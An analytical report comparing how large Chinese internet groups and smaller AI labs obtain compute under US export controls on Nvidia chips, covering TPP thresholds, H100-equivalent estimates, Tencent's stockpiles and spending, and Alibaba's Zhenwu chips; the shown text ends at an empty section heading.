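# Nvidia chip stockpiles and US export controls: large Chinese AI firms compared with smaller ones

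## Which chips are restricted, and how a Chinese firm gets computing power

US export controls on AI chips require a seller to get a government licence before sending the most powerful chips to China, or to a Chinese company anywhere else. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. It issued the first set in October 2022 and has rewritten them several times since. They cover chips from any maker, but most of the argument has been about the American company Nvidia, because Chinese developers prefer its chips. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) looked at 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90 per cent of them on Western hardware.

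The same chips are formally off limits to every company in China, but companies differ in how they can respond. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (the "internet groups") have large revenues from shopping, games, advertising and video, and run their own data centres. DeepSeek, Zhipu (which trades abroad as Z.ai), Moonshot and MiniMax (the "start-up labs") are younger companies whose main product is their AI models. Huawei fits neither group. It is as large as an internet group, but it designs and sells its own AI chips, the Ascend line, and a separate US measure bars it by name from buying Nvidia's.

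### What the chips do

An accelerator, also called an AI chip or a GPU (graphics processing unit, because Nvidia's line began with graphics processors), multiplies large grids of numbers and adds up the results very fast. A language model is made up of billions of numbers, called parameters, and nearly all the work of building or running one is this kind of multiplication. The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the processor and feeds it data, and links for exchanging results with other chips.

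To train a model, a developer runs text through it, measures how wrong its predictions are, calculates a small correction to every parameter, and repeats this many thousands of times. One chip would need centuries to train a large model, so developers split the work across thousands of chips, or hundreds of thousands for the most advanced models. The chips must combine their corrections before each new cycle, so slow links between them leave processors idle. Nvidia's NVLink moves up to 900 gigabytes a second per chip, compared with 64 for PCIe 4.0, the common standard connection, according to Blablová and Rahman.

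Inference, which means running the finished model for users, can tolerate weak or scattered chips much better than training can. Each request needs only one copy of the model, on one chip or a small linked group, and is processed independently of other requests. A firm can therefore serve some customers from good chips in one city and others from poor chips in another. Weak chips make answers slower or more expensive, especially for long documents, which need fast memory, but the service still works. Many Chinese teams therefore use Huawei's chips for inference and their scarce Nvidia chips for training.

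BIS has reasoned similarly. In October 2023 it invited proposals for chips that it could exempt from the controls because nobody could link them in large numbers. Its example was a sealed set of up to 256 accelerators with an external connection of no more than one gigabyte a second. Such a set could still train small and medium models, but BIS reasoned that it could not take part in training a very large one.

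### TPP and the H100-equivalent

To decide which chips need a licence, BIS uses a number that it calls total processing performance, or TPP. The definition is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate rate (in trillions per second) × bit length of the operation

The formula for total processing performance (TPP) includes a factor of 2 because chip makers' data sheets count a multiply-accumulate, which is one multiplication followed by one addition, as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. The TPP of a package with several processing units is the sum of their TPPs.

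The Nvidia H100, released in 2022, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. This data-sheet figure already includes the formula's factor of 2, so multiplying it by 16 gives the result, about 15,800. The result is the same for 8-bit numbers, because the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. A table in the National Law Review (2026) uses a less rounded speed and gives 15,832 for both the H100 and the later H200. The H200 has the same computing power as the H100 but more and faster memory, which the formula ignores.

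Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip needs a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a maker could avoid the rule by splitting one large chip into several small ones. Sellers could ship a middle band of chips below these limits, mostly with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800, to China without a full licence if they notified BIS first.

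Nvidia built the H20 for the Chinese market to fall below all of these limits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes it as six times less powerful than the H200, which implies a TPP of about 2,600. An analyst quoted in Mobile World Live's *Nvidia to write off $5.5B as US expands chip curbs* put it at 14 per cent of the throughput of Nvidia's high-end chip, or about 2,200 if he meant the H100. The lower figure fits better, because Nvidia designed the H20 to avoid the notification requirement, and a chip with a TPP of 2,600 would have triggered it unless its die were implausibly large.

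| Nvidia chip | TPP | One chip in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 2,200 to 2,600 (estimates) | about 0.15 |
| A100 | 4,992 | 0.3 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 1 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 1 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 2.3 |

The last column is in H100-equivalents (H100e), the unit used in most estimates of Chinese computing power. It reduces a firm's mix of chips from several years to one number. *AI Chip Owners*, by the research group Epoch AI, calculates it by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. By the estimates above, a firm with 70,000 H20s has about 10,000 H100e.

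Those 10,000 would not do the work of 10,000 real H100s. The unit leaves out memory, so an H200 counts for no more than an H100. It also leaves out software and the links between chips, on which large training runs depend. Nvidia's programming system CUDA has had more than fifteen years of refinement, while developers who use Huawei's equivalent, CANN, complain of crashes and thin documentation. Huawei's Ascend 910B is worth 0.38 of an H100 on 16-bit speed, and at their original prices the two chips offered equal computing power per dollar. Blablová and Rahman nonetheless rate the 910B as less useful for modern workloads at scale, because it has half the H100's memory bandwidth and less than half its link speed.

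Epoch AI's headline figures for "China" also count only chips that Chinese companies bought through official channels. They exclude smuggled chips, which Epoch estimates separately, and computing power that Chinese firms rent from foreign data centres.

### The rules, from October 2022

According to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, the first round of controls restricted both the advanced chips that developers use to train and run AI models and the machines that make such chips. In 2023, BIS defended introducing the controls quickly, writing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

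The 2022 test considered a chip's link speed as well as its computing power, so Nvidia was able to sell China the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links and almost the same computing power for AI work. In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed and based the test on TPP and density alone, which restricted both chips. The H800 had a TPP of about 15,800, the same as the H100, and the A800 had 4,992, the same as the A100 and four per cent above the limit.

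The 2023 rule also required a licence for sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going, and BIS said it would presume refusal. A Singapore subsidiary of Tencent therefore faced the same restrictions on buying H100s as Tencent itself. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), sellers then needed licences for about 40 countries and, worldwide, for companies with headquarters in China or a group of other restricted countries.

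Even so, Nvidia lawfully delivered roughly a million chips to China in 2024, most of them H800s and H20s, according to estimates cited by Blablová and Rahman. In April 2025 US officials told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence. They said the chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers, according to the news report *Nvidia expects $5.5-B hit as US targets chips sent to China*. The H20's TPP was far too low to trigger the existing rule, so officials based the new requirement on bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and purchase commitments, and the requirement froze orders that Tencent and others had rushed to place.

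The freeze lasted about three months. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump in person, and in July 2025 the company announced that it would get its licences. Trump went further that December, saying that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

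The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that decision into its rules in January 2026. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, BIS now judges each application to export to China on its merits instead of presuming refusal. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) attaches a long list of conditions, which matter mainly for the H200. The B200's TPP of 36,000 is well above the ceiling, and BIS still presumes refusal for it and the rest of the Blackwell generation. BIS also still presumes refusal for exports to Chinese companies' offices outside China, even for the H200.

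The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide tiered licensing scheme that the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025, had little direct effect on the companies in this report. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

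### The Entity List

The rules above all apply to a class of goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls its 2022 and 2023 controls "sector-based" in *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* (2024). The Entity List instead names companies. A supplier needs a licence to send a listed company goods that fall under US export rules, usually including ordinary ones, and BIS usually refuses it.

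A firm can be subject to both the chip rules and the Entity List. Between late 2023 and April 2025 the H20 was unrestricted, so Tencent or a small start-up could order it. Huawei could not, despite the chip's modest power, because it has been on the Entity List since 2019. Easing a chip rule doesn't help a listed company much, since the listing remains.

Whether a listing also covers a company's affiliates has been in dispute. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies. It suspended that extension from 10 November 2025, and the suspension was to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS renewed it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). During the suspension, a subsidiary that was not itself listed could in principle still buy what its parent could not.

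### Six routes to computing power

A Chinese firm that wants to train or run models can get computing power in six ways, and most firms use several at once.

| Route | What it demands of a firm | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Buy Nvidia chips while they are legal and store them | Cash, well before the firm needs the chips; a data centre | The stock ages, and the firm cannot add to it |
| Buy under a US licence | Cash; official approval in Washington and in Beijing | Either government can refuse or change the terms |
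| Rent in China | Regular payments, so revenue, investors or credit | The landlord faces the same controls and may need the chips itself |
| Rent abroad | Regular payments; a foreign landlord; since November 2026, growing legal risk | US rules on the landlord's own supply |
| Buy smuggled chips | Cash at a mark-up; middlemen; high legal risk | Seizure, fraud, no support from the maker |
| Use Chinese chips | Engineers to adapt the software; a place in the queue | Limited output, partly because of US limits on exports of HBM |

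Stockpiling favours firms that have money early. The H100's original retail price was about $44,000, so 10,000 of them would have cost some $440 million before servers, buildings and electricity. They would draw 7 megawatts at full load, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre needs about twice as much power as its chips. A large internet company can pay for this out of income and use the chips for advertising or cloud customers if its AI plans change, whereas a start-up has to persuade investors to fund hardware for a model it has not yet built.

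Renting replaces that outlay with a monthly bill. Even OpenAI and Anthropic rent the great majority of the computing power they use. But while American cloud companies can buy any chip on the market, Chinese ones can rent out only the chips they have managed to acquire under the controls. The biggest Chinese providers also include internet groups that train competing models.

Renting chips abroad avoids that ceiling, and for years it appeared lawful. The 2023 rule required a licence for chips that went to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not expressly cover a foreign data centre that kept the chips and sold time on them. In 2023 BIS asked for public comment on what further rules such services might need. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand grew quickly while the rules left this gap. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to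 AI chips*, Singh reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. The estimate predates the effects of the BIS rule of 19 November 2026, which requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that supply Chinese companies on a large scale.

Chinese chips cost less per unit than Nvidia's but take more labour to use. A team that has written its training code for Nvidia's CUDA software has to move it to Huawei's CANN and then maintain it. Huawei has sent engineers to help major customers do this, including Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek, which is considerable help for firms large enough to receive it. Using certain Huawei chips also carries some legal risk, since the US government says it may break US rules. A firm can also design its own accelerator, as Alibaba has, but it then needs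 a factory willing and able to make the chip, and US rules limit which foreign factories may do so.

### From chips to a training run

Researchers estimate the computing power that went into a model with a simple product:

training computation = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

If speed is in operations per second and time is in seconds, the result is a total number of operations. The peak speed is listed on the data sheet, or can be calculated by dividing the TPP by the bit length. Utilisation is the share of that peak the chips deliver over the whole run.

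The number of chips a firm can use in one training run is often well below its total stock. Some chips are serving users, and others are in a different city or belong to a generation that does not work well with the rest. A firm that reaches 50,000 H100e by adding up old A100s, H20s and rented time cannot normally use all of it in one run.

Utilisation is the hardest term to know from outside, and poor links and poor software reduce it. Tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Blablová and Rahman cite, found that H100s reach 700 to 750 trillion operations a second on plain matrix multiplication, or 70 to 75 per cent of their peak. Real training runs achieve less, because the chips also spend time on memory and communication. For Huawei's Ascend 910C, the same article takes DeepSeek's finding that the chip reached about 60 per cent of the H100's performance, applies that figure to the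 H100's peak, and concludes that the 910C delivers about 80 per cent of its own theoretical maximum. If DeepSeek was comparing speeds that both chips achieved in practice, as seems more natural, the 910C delivers nearer 57 per cent of its maximum, and its disadvantage is larger than the data sheets suggest.

A firm short of chips can most easily compensate by running them for longer. With a quarter of the chips, the same training run takes four times as long if nothing else changes. But a run that takes a year instead of three months occupies machines that the firm also needs for experiments and paying customers, and the model comes out nine months later, when competitors have also had nine more months to work on theirs.

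## Tencent: working from stockpiled Nvidia chips

Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and earns most of its money from games, advertising and payments. It also develops a family of language models called Hunyuan, whose recent versions are Hy3 and Hy4. From late 2023, its managers assured investors that it had bought enough Nvidia chips in time and could keep working with them. In November 2026, they said the next Hunyuan model would probably take longer to train.

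### The H800 stock of 2023

Tencent already had a large stock of Nvidia's H800 chips when BIS restricted them in October 2023. Its president, Martin Lau, told analysts the following month that Tencent had been the first company to order the H800 and had one of the largest inventories of AI chips in China. BNN Bloomberg's *Tencent Stockpiled Nvidia AI Chips for a Couple of Generations* reports that he estimated the H800s would last for at least another couple of generations of Tencent's Hunyuan model.

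He expected the damage to fall on Tencent's cloud business, which could no longer buy such chips to rent out. According to the transcript in AllMind AI's *Q3 2023 Tencent Holdings Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), Tencent planned to move as much inference as it could to weaker chips, keep most of the strong ones for training, and look for a Chinese source of training chips. Tencent roughly followed this plan for the next three years.

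Lau measured Tencent's chip stockpile by how many more generations of Hunyuan it could train. Tencent decides how large each generation is, so it can always train one more by making the models smaller. Investors could therefore infer from his estimate that work on Hunyuan would continue, but very little about whether Hunyuan would keep up with models trained on newer chips.

### The H20 rush of early 2025

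The H20 went on sale in China in the first half of 2024, and the internet groups soon began preparing for Washington to block it too. Demand jumped in early 2025 with the success of DeepSeek, whose model Tencent built into WeChat in February. According to KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, reprinted from Nikkei Asia, the three groups asked Nvidia for a total of about one million H20s, roughly a year's supply, by the end of May if possible. Washington began requiring a licence for H20 exports in April, and Nvidia delivered fewer chips than the groups had requested.

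Nikkei's sources put the rush orders at more than $12 billion, of which several billion dollars' worth shipped in time. The Information reported a higher figure of at least $16 billion in H20 orders from Chinese companies, including these three, in the first three months of 2025. All of these numbers come from unnamed sources. They are at least compatible, since a million chips for $12 billion to $16 billion works out to $12,000 to $16,000 each. They do not show how many chips any one company received.

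ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was among the most aggressive buyers and may have sold some of its chips to rivals. Chen, in *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says*, relays an account by the Chinese business outlet Caijing, which relied on unnamed sources. Caijing reported that ByteDance had built up a stock worth about 100 billion yuan ($13.7 billion) and offered less than 10 per cent of its computing power for sale. It also reported that Tencent bought about 2 billion yuan's worth of chips in the first quarter of 2025, mostly H20s, partly to run its chatbot Yuanbao, and that Alibaba bought some too. ByteDance called the report untrue.

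The figure of 100 billion yuan is hard to believe if it covers only H20s. At the prices above, it would buy 850,000 to 1.1 million chips, about as many as all three groups had asked for and more than Nvidia delivered to them. It would also equal four fifths of Nvidia's sales in China in the year to January 2025. The figure may include older chips, whole servers or orders that never arrived, or it may be too high. Tencent's reported purchase of around 20,000 H20s, or about 3,000 H100e, is more plausible. That would be a useful addition to its stock, but too small to count as a second stockpile.

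### What a million H20s amount to

At about 0.15 of an H100 each, the million chips on order come to:

1,000,000 × 0.15 = 150,000 H100e

Estimates of the H20's TPP vary, giving a range of roughly 140,000 to 165,000. If Nvidia delivered half of the order, the three groups shared about 75,000.

The H20 is better for inference than this conversion suggests, because its memory is fast. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all of the model's parameters from memory. The H20's memory delivers 4 terabytes a second, so with a 70-gigabyte model it can give a single user at most about 57 tokens a second. The standard H100's memory delivers 3.35 terabytes a second, which limits it to about 48. With only one user, most of the H100's extra computing power goes unused.

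Providers normally serve many users at once, so each time the chip reads the model from memory, it produces a token for every user. Adding users increases the arithmetic but leaves the amount of reading about the same. With this 70-gigabyte model, the H20 reaches the limit of its arithmetic capacity at somewhat under 40 simultaneous users, while the H100 would in principle reach its limit at about 300. In practice the H100 runs out of memory first, because the chip must also store a running record of each conversation. After loading the model, the H100 has only 10 of its 80 gigabytes left for those records, while the H20 has 26 of its 96.

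How useful an H20 is for inference thus depends on the model, the length of the conversations and the number of users per chip. Nikkei rates it at about 10 per cent of an H100 for training and 20 per cent for inference, but does not explain how it arrived at the figures. According to Chen's account of a report in The Information, many of the orders in early 2025 were for an upgraded H20 with the faster memory of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The upgrade improves inference but does not change the H100-equivalent figure.

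Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong, told Nikkei that Chinese developers trained many of their large models on H100s and H800s bought earlier, and that Chinese chips could partly replace the H20 for small and medium models. He thought running out of H100s and H800s would be much more serious. Tencent's H20s could take over inference work from its H800s but were a poor replacement for them in training.

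### Which work got the chips

In May 2025, a month after the H20 ban, Lau described how Tencent was dividing its stockpile (AllMind AI, *TCEHY Q1 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025). Work that earned money immediately came first, mainly choosing which advertisements and videos to show each user. Training Hunyuan came next and needed the better chips. Renting chips to cloud customers had low priority while supply was short. Using chips to choose better advertisements raises revenue within months, which helps pay for more chips.

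Lau also said that the stock would now last for "a few more generations", a slightly more generous phrase than in 2023, although Tencent had used the H800s for eighteen months in the meantime. His reason was that training needed fewer chips than people had believed. Caixin Global's *Tencent Pushes Forward on AI Despite US Chip Curbs* (2025) reports his argument that American companies thought better models required ever larger clusters, but Tencent had trained on a smaller cluster over the previous few months with very good results, which left more chips for later models. He added that much of the remaining improvement would come from post-training (further training after a model has learned from its main body of text), which does not need a very large cluster.

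He expected inference to need more chips than training, because models that reason step by step produce many more tokens per question, and agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, produce even more. He proposed to meet the need mainly through software, since doubling the efficiency of inference has the same effect as doubling the number of chips used for it. Tencent would also use other chips that it could buy legally, and smaller models for simple jobs.

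Other industry executives told the Financial Times that their Nvidia stocks would be enough for AI development until early 2026, and that switching to other chips would take about three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tech companies scramble to ditch Nvidia as Washington tightens export controls*.

By August 2025 Lau's wording was narrower. He said that Tencent had enough chips for "training and continuous upgrade of our existing models" (Li, 2025, *Tencent Says It Has Enough AI Chip Stockpile for Models*). In November he said that Tencent had enough GPUs for internal use but that its cloud revenue would be growing faster without the shortage (Sun, *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model Despite Chip Shortage*).

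Tencent's managers were franker the following May, saying that the company had "paid the price" for putting its own services first, according to the transcript in AllMind AI's *TCEHY Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). They said most large cloud companies have one main internal use for their chips. Tencent had Hunyuan, AI features in WeChat, Yuanbao, advertising, and its AI agents for office work and programming (WorkBuddy and CodeBuddy), and it could supply them all only because it rented out so few chips. This also hurt smaller companies, because start-up labs that wanted to rent Nvidia chips in China found one of the country's largest stocks mostly closed to them.

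### Capital spending

Tencent's capital spending followed the supply of chips more closely than the company's plans. It rose by 221 per cent in 2024, when Tencent could buy Nvidia's H20 chips, and fell by 24 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. Managers told analysts that neither their AI strategy nor their forecast of demand had changed. Spending fell because Tencent could not get the chips, according to AllMind AI's *Q3 2025 Tencent Holdings Ltd Earnings Call* (2025).

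| Quarter | Capital spending (billion yuan) | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Third, 2023 | 8.0 | Growing investment in GPUs and servers |
| Third, 2024 | about 17 | H20 on open sale |
| Third, 2025 | 13.0 | AI chips hard to obtain |
| First, 2026 | 31.9 | Faster spending on servers |
| Second, 2026 | 52.8 | Large prepayments for computing power on top |
| Third, 2026 | 81.4 | The same, with high equipment prices |

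The last figure is 527 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026). Much of that increase comes from the comparison with a weak quarter in 2025. Spending rose a little under fivefold from the third quarter of 2024. Even so, Tencent spent 84.7 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than the roughly 79 billion it spent in all of 2025, according to HeadTopics' *Tencent Q3 Revenue Misses Estimates*.

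Capital spending also leaves out Tencent's prepayments to suppliers of computing power. The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026) reports free cash flow for the third quarter as minus 69.1 billion yuan, or plus 16.9 billion without the prepayments. The difference, 86 billion yuan, is larger than that quarter's capital spending. Tencent had net cash of 146.9 billion yuan at the end of March 2026 and net debt of 13.7 billion six months later.

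By this time Tencent was no longer relying on its stockpile. In May its managers had told analysts to expect a substantial increase in spending in the second half of the year, as Chinese-designed chips became available month by month. Its other sources were licensed H200s and chips rented abroad, which later sections cover. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) reports that Tencent expects to keep spending at about this level through 2027, and that Lau expects equipment prices to fall substantially in 2028. If the chips Tencent stored in 2023 and 2025 had met all its needs, it would have had little reason to buy so heavily at what its own president considered a bad price.

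### How a stockpile loses value

A stockpile loses some of its value because AI chips run hot for months and a few fail, and a Chinese owner cannot order a replacement H100 or H800 from Nvidia. Most of the loss, though, comes from competitors who can still buy Blackwell chips, each of which is more useful to them than the stockpiled chips were to their owner even when new.

In this example, two firms each start with 100,000 H100e. One adds none and loses 5 per cent of its chips to failure each year, which is an assumed rate, not a measured one. The other doubles its stock every year. The last column shows how long the first firm would need to match a three-month training run by the second, if both devote the same share of their chips to the run and use them equally well.

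| Year | Firm (H100e) | Rival (H100e) | Firm as share of rival | Time to match the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100% | 3 months |
| 1 | 95,000 | 200,000 | 48% | 6 months |
| 2 | 90,250 | 400,000 | 23% | 13 months |
| 3 | 85,700 | 800,000 | 11% | 28 months |

After two years, the firm would still have 90% of its chips but less than a quarter of its rival's computing power. By the third year, it would finish copying the rival's model more than two years after the rival finished the original.

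Better software lets the same chips do much more work. Lau said in November 2026 that computing efficiency in training and inference was doubling every year. If so, the firm's 90,250 H100e in year 2 do as much work as 361,000 did in year 0, and it can train a much better model than it could then. But the rival's 400,000 now do the work of 1.6 million, so the firm's share is still 23 per cent. Software narrows the gap only to the extent that the rival lacks it, and Chinese and American developers read many of the same papers.

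As user demand grows, less computing power is left for training. Suppose 30,000 of the firm's original 100,000 H100e serve users. If demand triples while efficiency doubles, serving takes 45,000, and the amount left for training falls from 70,000 to 55,000. If demand rises tenfold with the same efficiency gain, serving would take 150,000, more than the whole stock. A tenfold rise is plausible. In May 2026 Tencent said its products were using at least ten times as many tokens with Hunyuan 3 as with Hunyuan 2, and by the autumn WorkBuddy alone was using over 100 trillion tokens a day.

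### Did efficient software make the stock sufficient?

Lau's May 2025 forecast held up for a while. Tencent rebuilt its training systems in February 2026, then released a preview of Hy3 in late April, the finished Hy3 in July, a preview of Hy4 on 28 August and the finished Hy4 on 4 November, according to *小微日活3000万* by the technology blogger 卫夕指北 (2026). Counted generously, these releases amount to "a few more generations". The Hy3 preview was a deliberately small model that Tencent built to check its new methods. How much of this training ran on the stored chips is unknown, since Tencent also had other sources by then.

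On 16 November 2026 BIS released its rule on foreign data centres, and Lau answered questions about it two days later. He said training would suffer and the next version of Hunyuan might take longer in the short term. TMTPost's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026) reports that in the same answer he called Hy4's training already highly efficient. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* quotes his explanation that everyone in China now had less advanced computing power, regardless of when they began leasing or building abroad.

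The rule applied to data centres in other countries, so Tencent kept whatever H800s and H20s it owned in China. If those chips and efficient software had been enough to train the next Hunyuan on time, the rule would not have affected the schedule. Tencent had therefore most likely been counting on advanced chips from outside its stock. The lost rentals may not fully explain the delay, because Nvidia had also stopped shipping the H200 by then.

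Lau's answer on one earnings call is limited evidence. A US rule is a convenient explanation for a delay that may have other causes, and he did not say how long the delay would be. But he had spent three years reassuring investors about chips, and admitting a problem was not in his interest.

The claim about software held up much better for inference. James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, said on the same call that the cloud business was mostly running inference, which it could do on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Hy4 Flash, a smaller version of Hy4, costs 95 per cent less than the full model. Tencent had also begun to rent out more of its GPUs, though a quarter earlier it had said it would not resell computing power at a 30 per cent profit. So Tencent could have computing power to sell and still be short of the kind it needed for training.

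Efficiency gains probably save more chips in inference than in training, because the task stays the same. If Tencent halves the computation needed to run Hy4, it can serve the same users with half the chips, and it keeps that saving until demand catches up. In training, a developer usually uses the saved computation to build a more capable model, because its competitors are doing the same. The 2025 claim was about right for a company content to set its own target for the next Hunyuan model, but too optimistic for one trying to release a better model every two months.

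Lau expects Chinese chips to take over eventually and thinks the US rule will speed that up. Tencent is withdrawing from some computing contracts it had already paid for, according to 卫夕指北, and Mitchell said the prepayments might flow back in some future quarters. Investors had expected Hy5 around the turn of the year.

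## Alibaba: its own chips and its own cloud

Tencent kept most of its Nvidia chips for its own products, leaving too few for its cloud customers. Alibaba would lose more by doing the same, because renting out computing power is one of its main businesses. Alibaba develops the Qwen family of language models, and its subsidiary T-Head designs the Zhenwu AI chips. Alibaba joined the rush to buy H20s in early 2025, but by late 2026 its plans for both training and the cloud depended on Zhenwu chips.

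### The Zhenwu chips

T-Head announced three Zhenwu chips in 2026: the 810E in January, the M890 in May and the V900 in September. The V900 is not yet in mass production. The published specifications give each chip's memory and the speed of its links to other chips, but Alibaba describes computing power by comparison with earlier chips. Alibaba says the M890 has three times the performance of the 810E, and its chief executive, Eddie Wu, claimed another threefold gain for the V900.

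Industry insiders told TechNode (2026) that Alibaba's 810E performs about as well as Nvidia's H20. Caixin Global (2026) placed it between the H20 and the stronger A800, which puts it at roughly 0.15 to 0.3 of an H100's performance.

| Chip | Memory | Link speed per second | Implied computing power (H100e) | Chips needed to hold Qwen 3.8 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 810E | 96 GB | 700 GB | 0.15 to 0.3 | 25 |
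| M890 | 144 GB | 800 GB | 0.45 to 0.9 | 17 |
| V900 | 216 GB | 1,200 GB | 1.4 to 2.7 | 12 |

The memory and link figures are from TrendForce. The last column is for a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, the size of Qwen 3.8 Max, with each parameter stored in one byte and no memory set aside for users' conversations.

The top of the V900's range would put it ahead of Nvidia's B200, which is equivalent to 2.3 H100s. That is hard to believe, since Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told a US House committee that individual Chinese chips would probably stay well behind Nvidia's Blackwell generation. "Three times the performance" is also a loose measure, because a chip that gains support for 4-bit numbers can double its headline speed without doing 8-bit work any faster.

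Alibaba probably had few finished V900s to measure when it made the claim. In August Wu said that T-Head's second-generation chip would reach tape-out (when the finished design goes to the factory) in the second half of the year, according to TechNode's *Alibaba expects second-generation T-Head chip to tape out and enter production* (2026). The M890 was already on sale in Alibaba's cloud by then, so he most likely meant the V900. Mass production is due in the first quarter of 2027, about half a year before the launch date in TrendForce's account. Another chip, the J900, is due in 2028.

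Alibaba has not publicly named the factory that makes the chips. Wu calls them domestic, which suggests that a Chinese factory makes them, and Chan names SMIC and Hua Hong as the country's main foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs). Neither can buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns on silicon, so they repeat steps on older machines. This raises the cost of each chip and the share that are faulty. Chan calls Chinese foundry capacity the country's main bottleneck in the near term. T-Head has to compete for it with other Chinese designers, including Huawei, whose output is far larger.

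T-Head's shipments are substantial all the same. Alibaba reported 470,000 chips in March 2026, according to a summary by VectorShift, and Quartz (2026) gives a total of more than 560,000 in May. If all of them matched the 810E, they would come to:

560,000 × 0.15 to 0.3 = 84,000 to 168,000 H100e

That is about as much as the million H20s Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance together tried to buy in 2025. It is an upper estimate if the total includes weaker early chips. Some of the chips also went to outside customers.

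The shipment figures are Alibaba's own, but an outside forecast makes them plausible. The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs* reports that Morgan Stanley expected Alibaba to take about 5 per cent of China's market for domestic AI chips in 2026, and Huawei 62 per cent. Huawei expected AI chip revenue of about $12 billion, so a 5 per cent share would be worth about $1 billion. VectorShift puts T-Head's annual revenue at 10 billion yuan, or $1.5 billion, which is of the same order of magnitude. The gap may come from chips Alibaba sells to itself.

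### Can they train a very large model?

On Alibaba's earnings call of 19 November 2026, Wu said that T-Head's current chips "are already capable of fully supporting" the training of ultra-large models, according to Ganglani. Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) instead reports that he expects full support by the first quarter of 2027, when V900 production starts. Both accounts and TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026) report that Alibaba is already training its next Qwen model on T-Head chips.

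Nobody outside Alibaba appears to have published a test of a training run on Zhenwu chips. All three reports draw on the same call, so they don't independently confirm Wu's claim. Wu also did not say how much of the training the chips are doing. His statement would fit whether Alibaba is training the model from the beginning on its own chips or using them only for post-training, which is a smaller job. Alibaba had released its flagship Qwen4-Max days earlier. Wu's claim was about the next model, so Qwen4-Max probably depended at least partly on other chips.

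The evidence for inference is better. In August Wu said that Alibaba's cloud was serving two very large models to outside customers on M890 supernodes (groups of chips linked closely enough to work almost as one machine), according to the transcript in StatementDog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿* (2026). The models were Qwen 3.8 Max and the start-up Moonshot's Kimi K3. This is also Alibaba's own account, but paying customers would notice if the service did not work.

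Success at inference says little about training. To serve Qwen 3.8 Max, 17 M890s can hold the parameters. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter instead of one, because the chips must also store the corrections and their running averages:

2.4 trillion × 16 bytes = 38,400 GB, or 267 M890s

Those 267 chips would only be enough to hold the model in memory. A developer needs many thousands to finish training in a few months, and one failed chip or link can stop the whole run. The largest Zhenwu clusters that TechNode described in January had 10,000 chips. If those chips were 810Es, each cluster was equivalent to 1,500 to 3,000 H100s.

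Wu promised V900 clusters of up to 500,000 chips, according to *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China’s most powerful AI chip* (2026). A cluster of that size would need almost as many chips as T-Head had shipped from the whole line by May 2026. The figure is the most chips the network can connect, and Alibaba has given no date for building a cluster that large.

Wu's other remarks on the same call weaken the claim. He said it was too early to know how the new US rule on foreign data centres would affect Qwen. If T-Head's chips could already do all the training, the rule would make little difference. He may have been cautious with investors, but the simpler explanation is that Alibaba still wanted Nvidia chips abroad for some of the work.

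### Qwen or the customers

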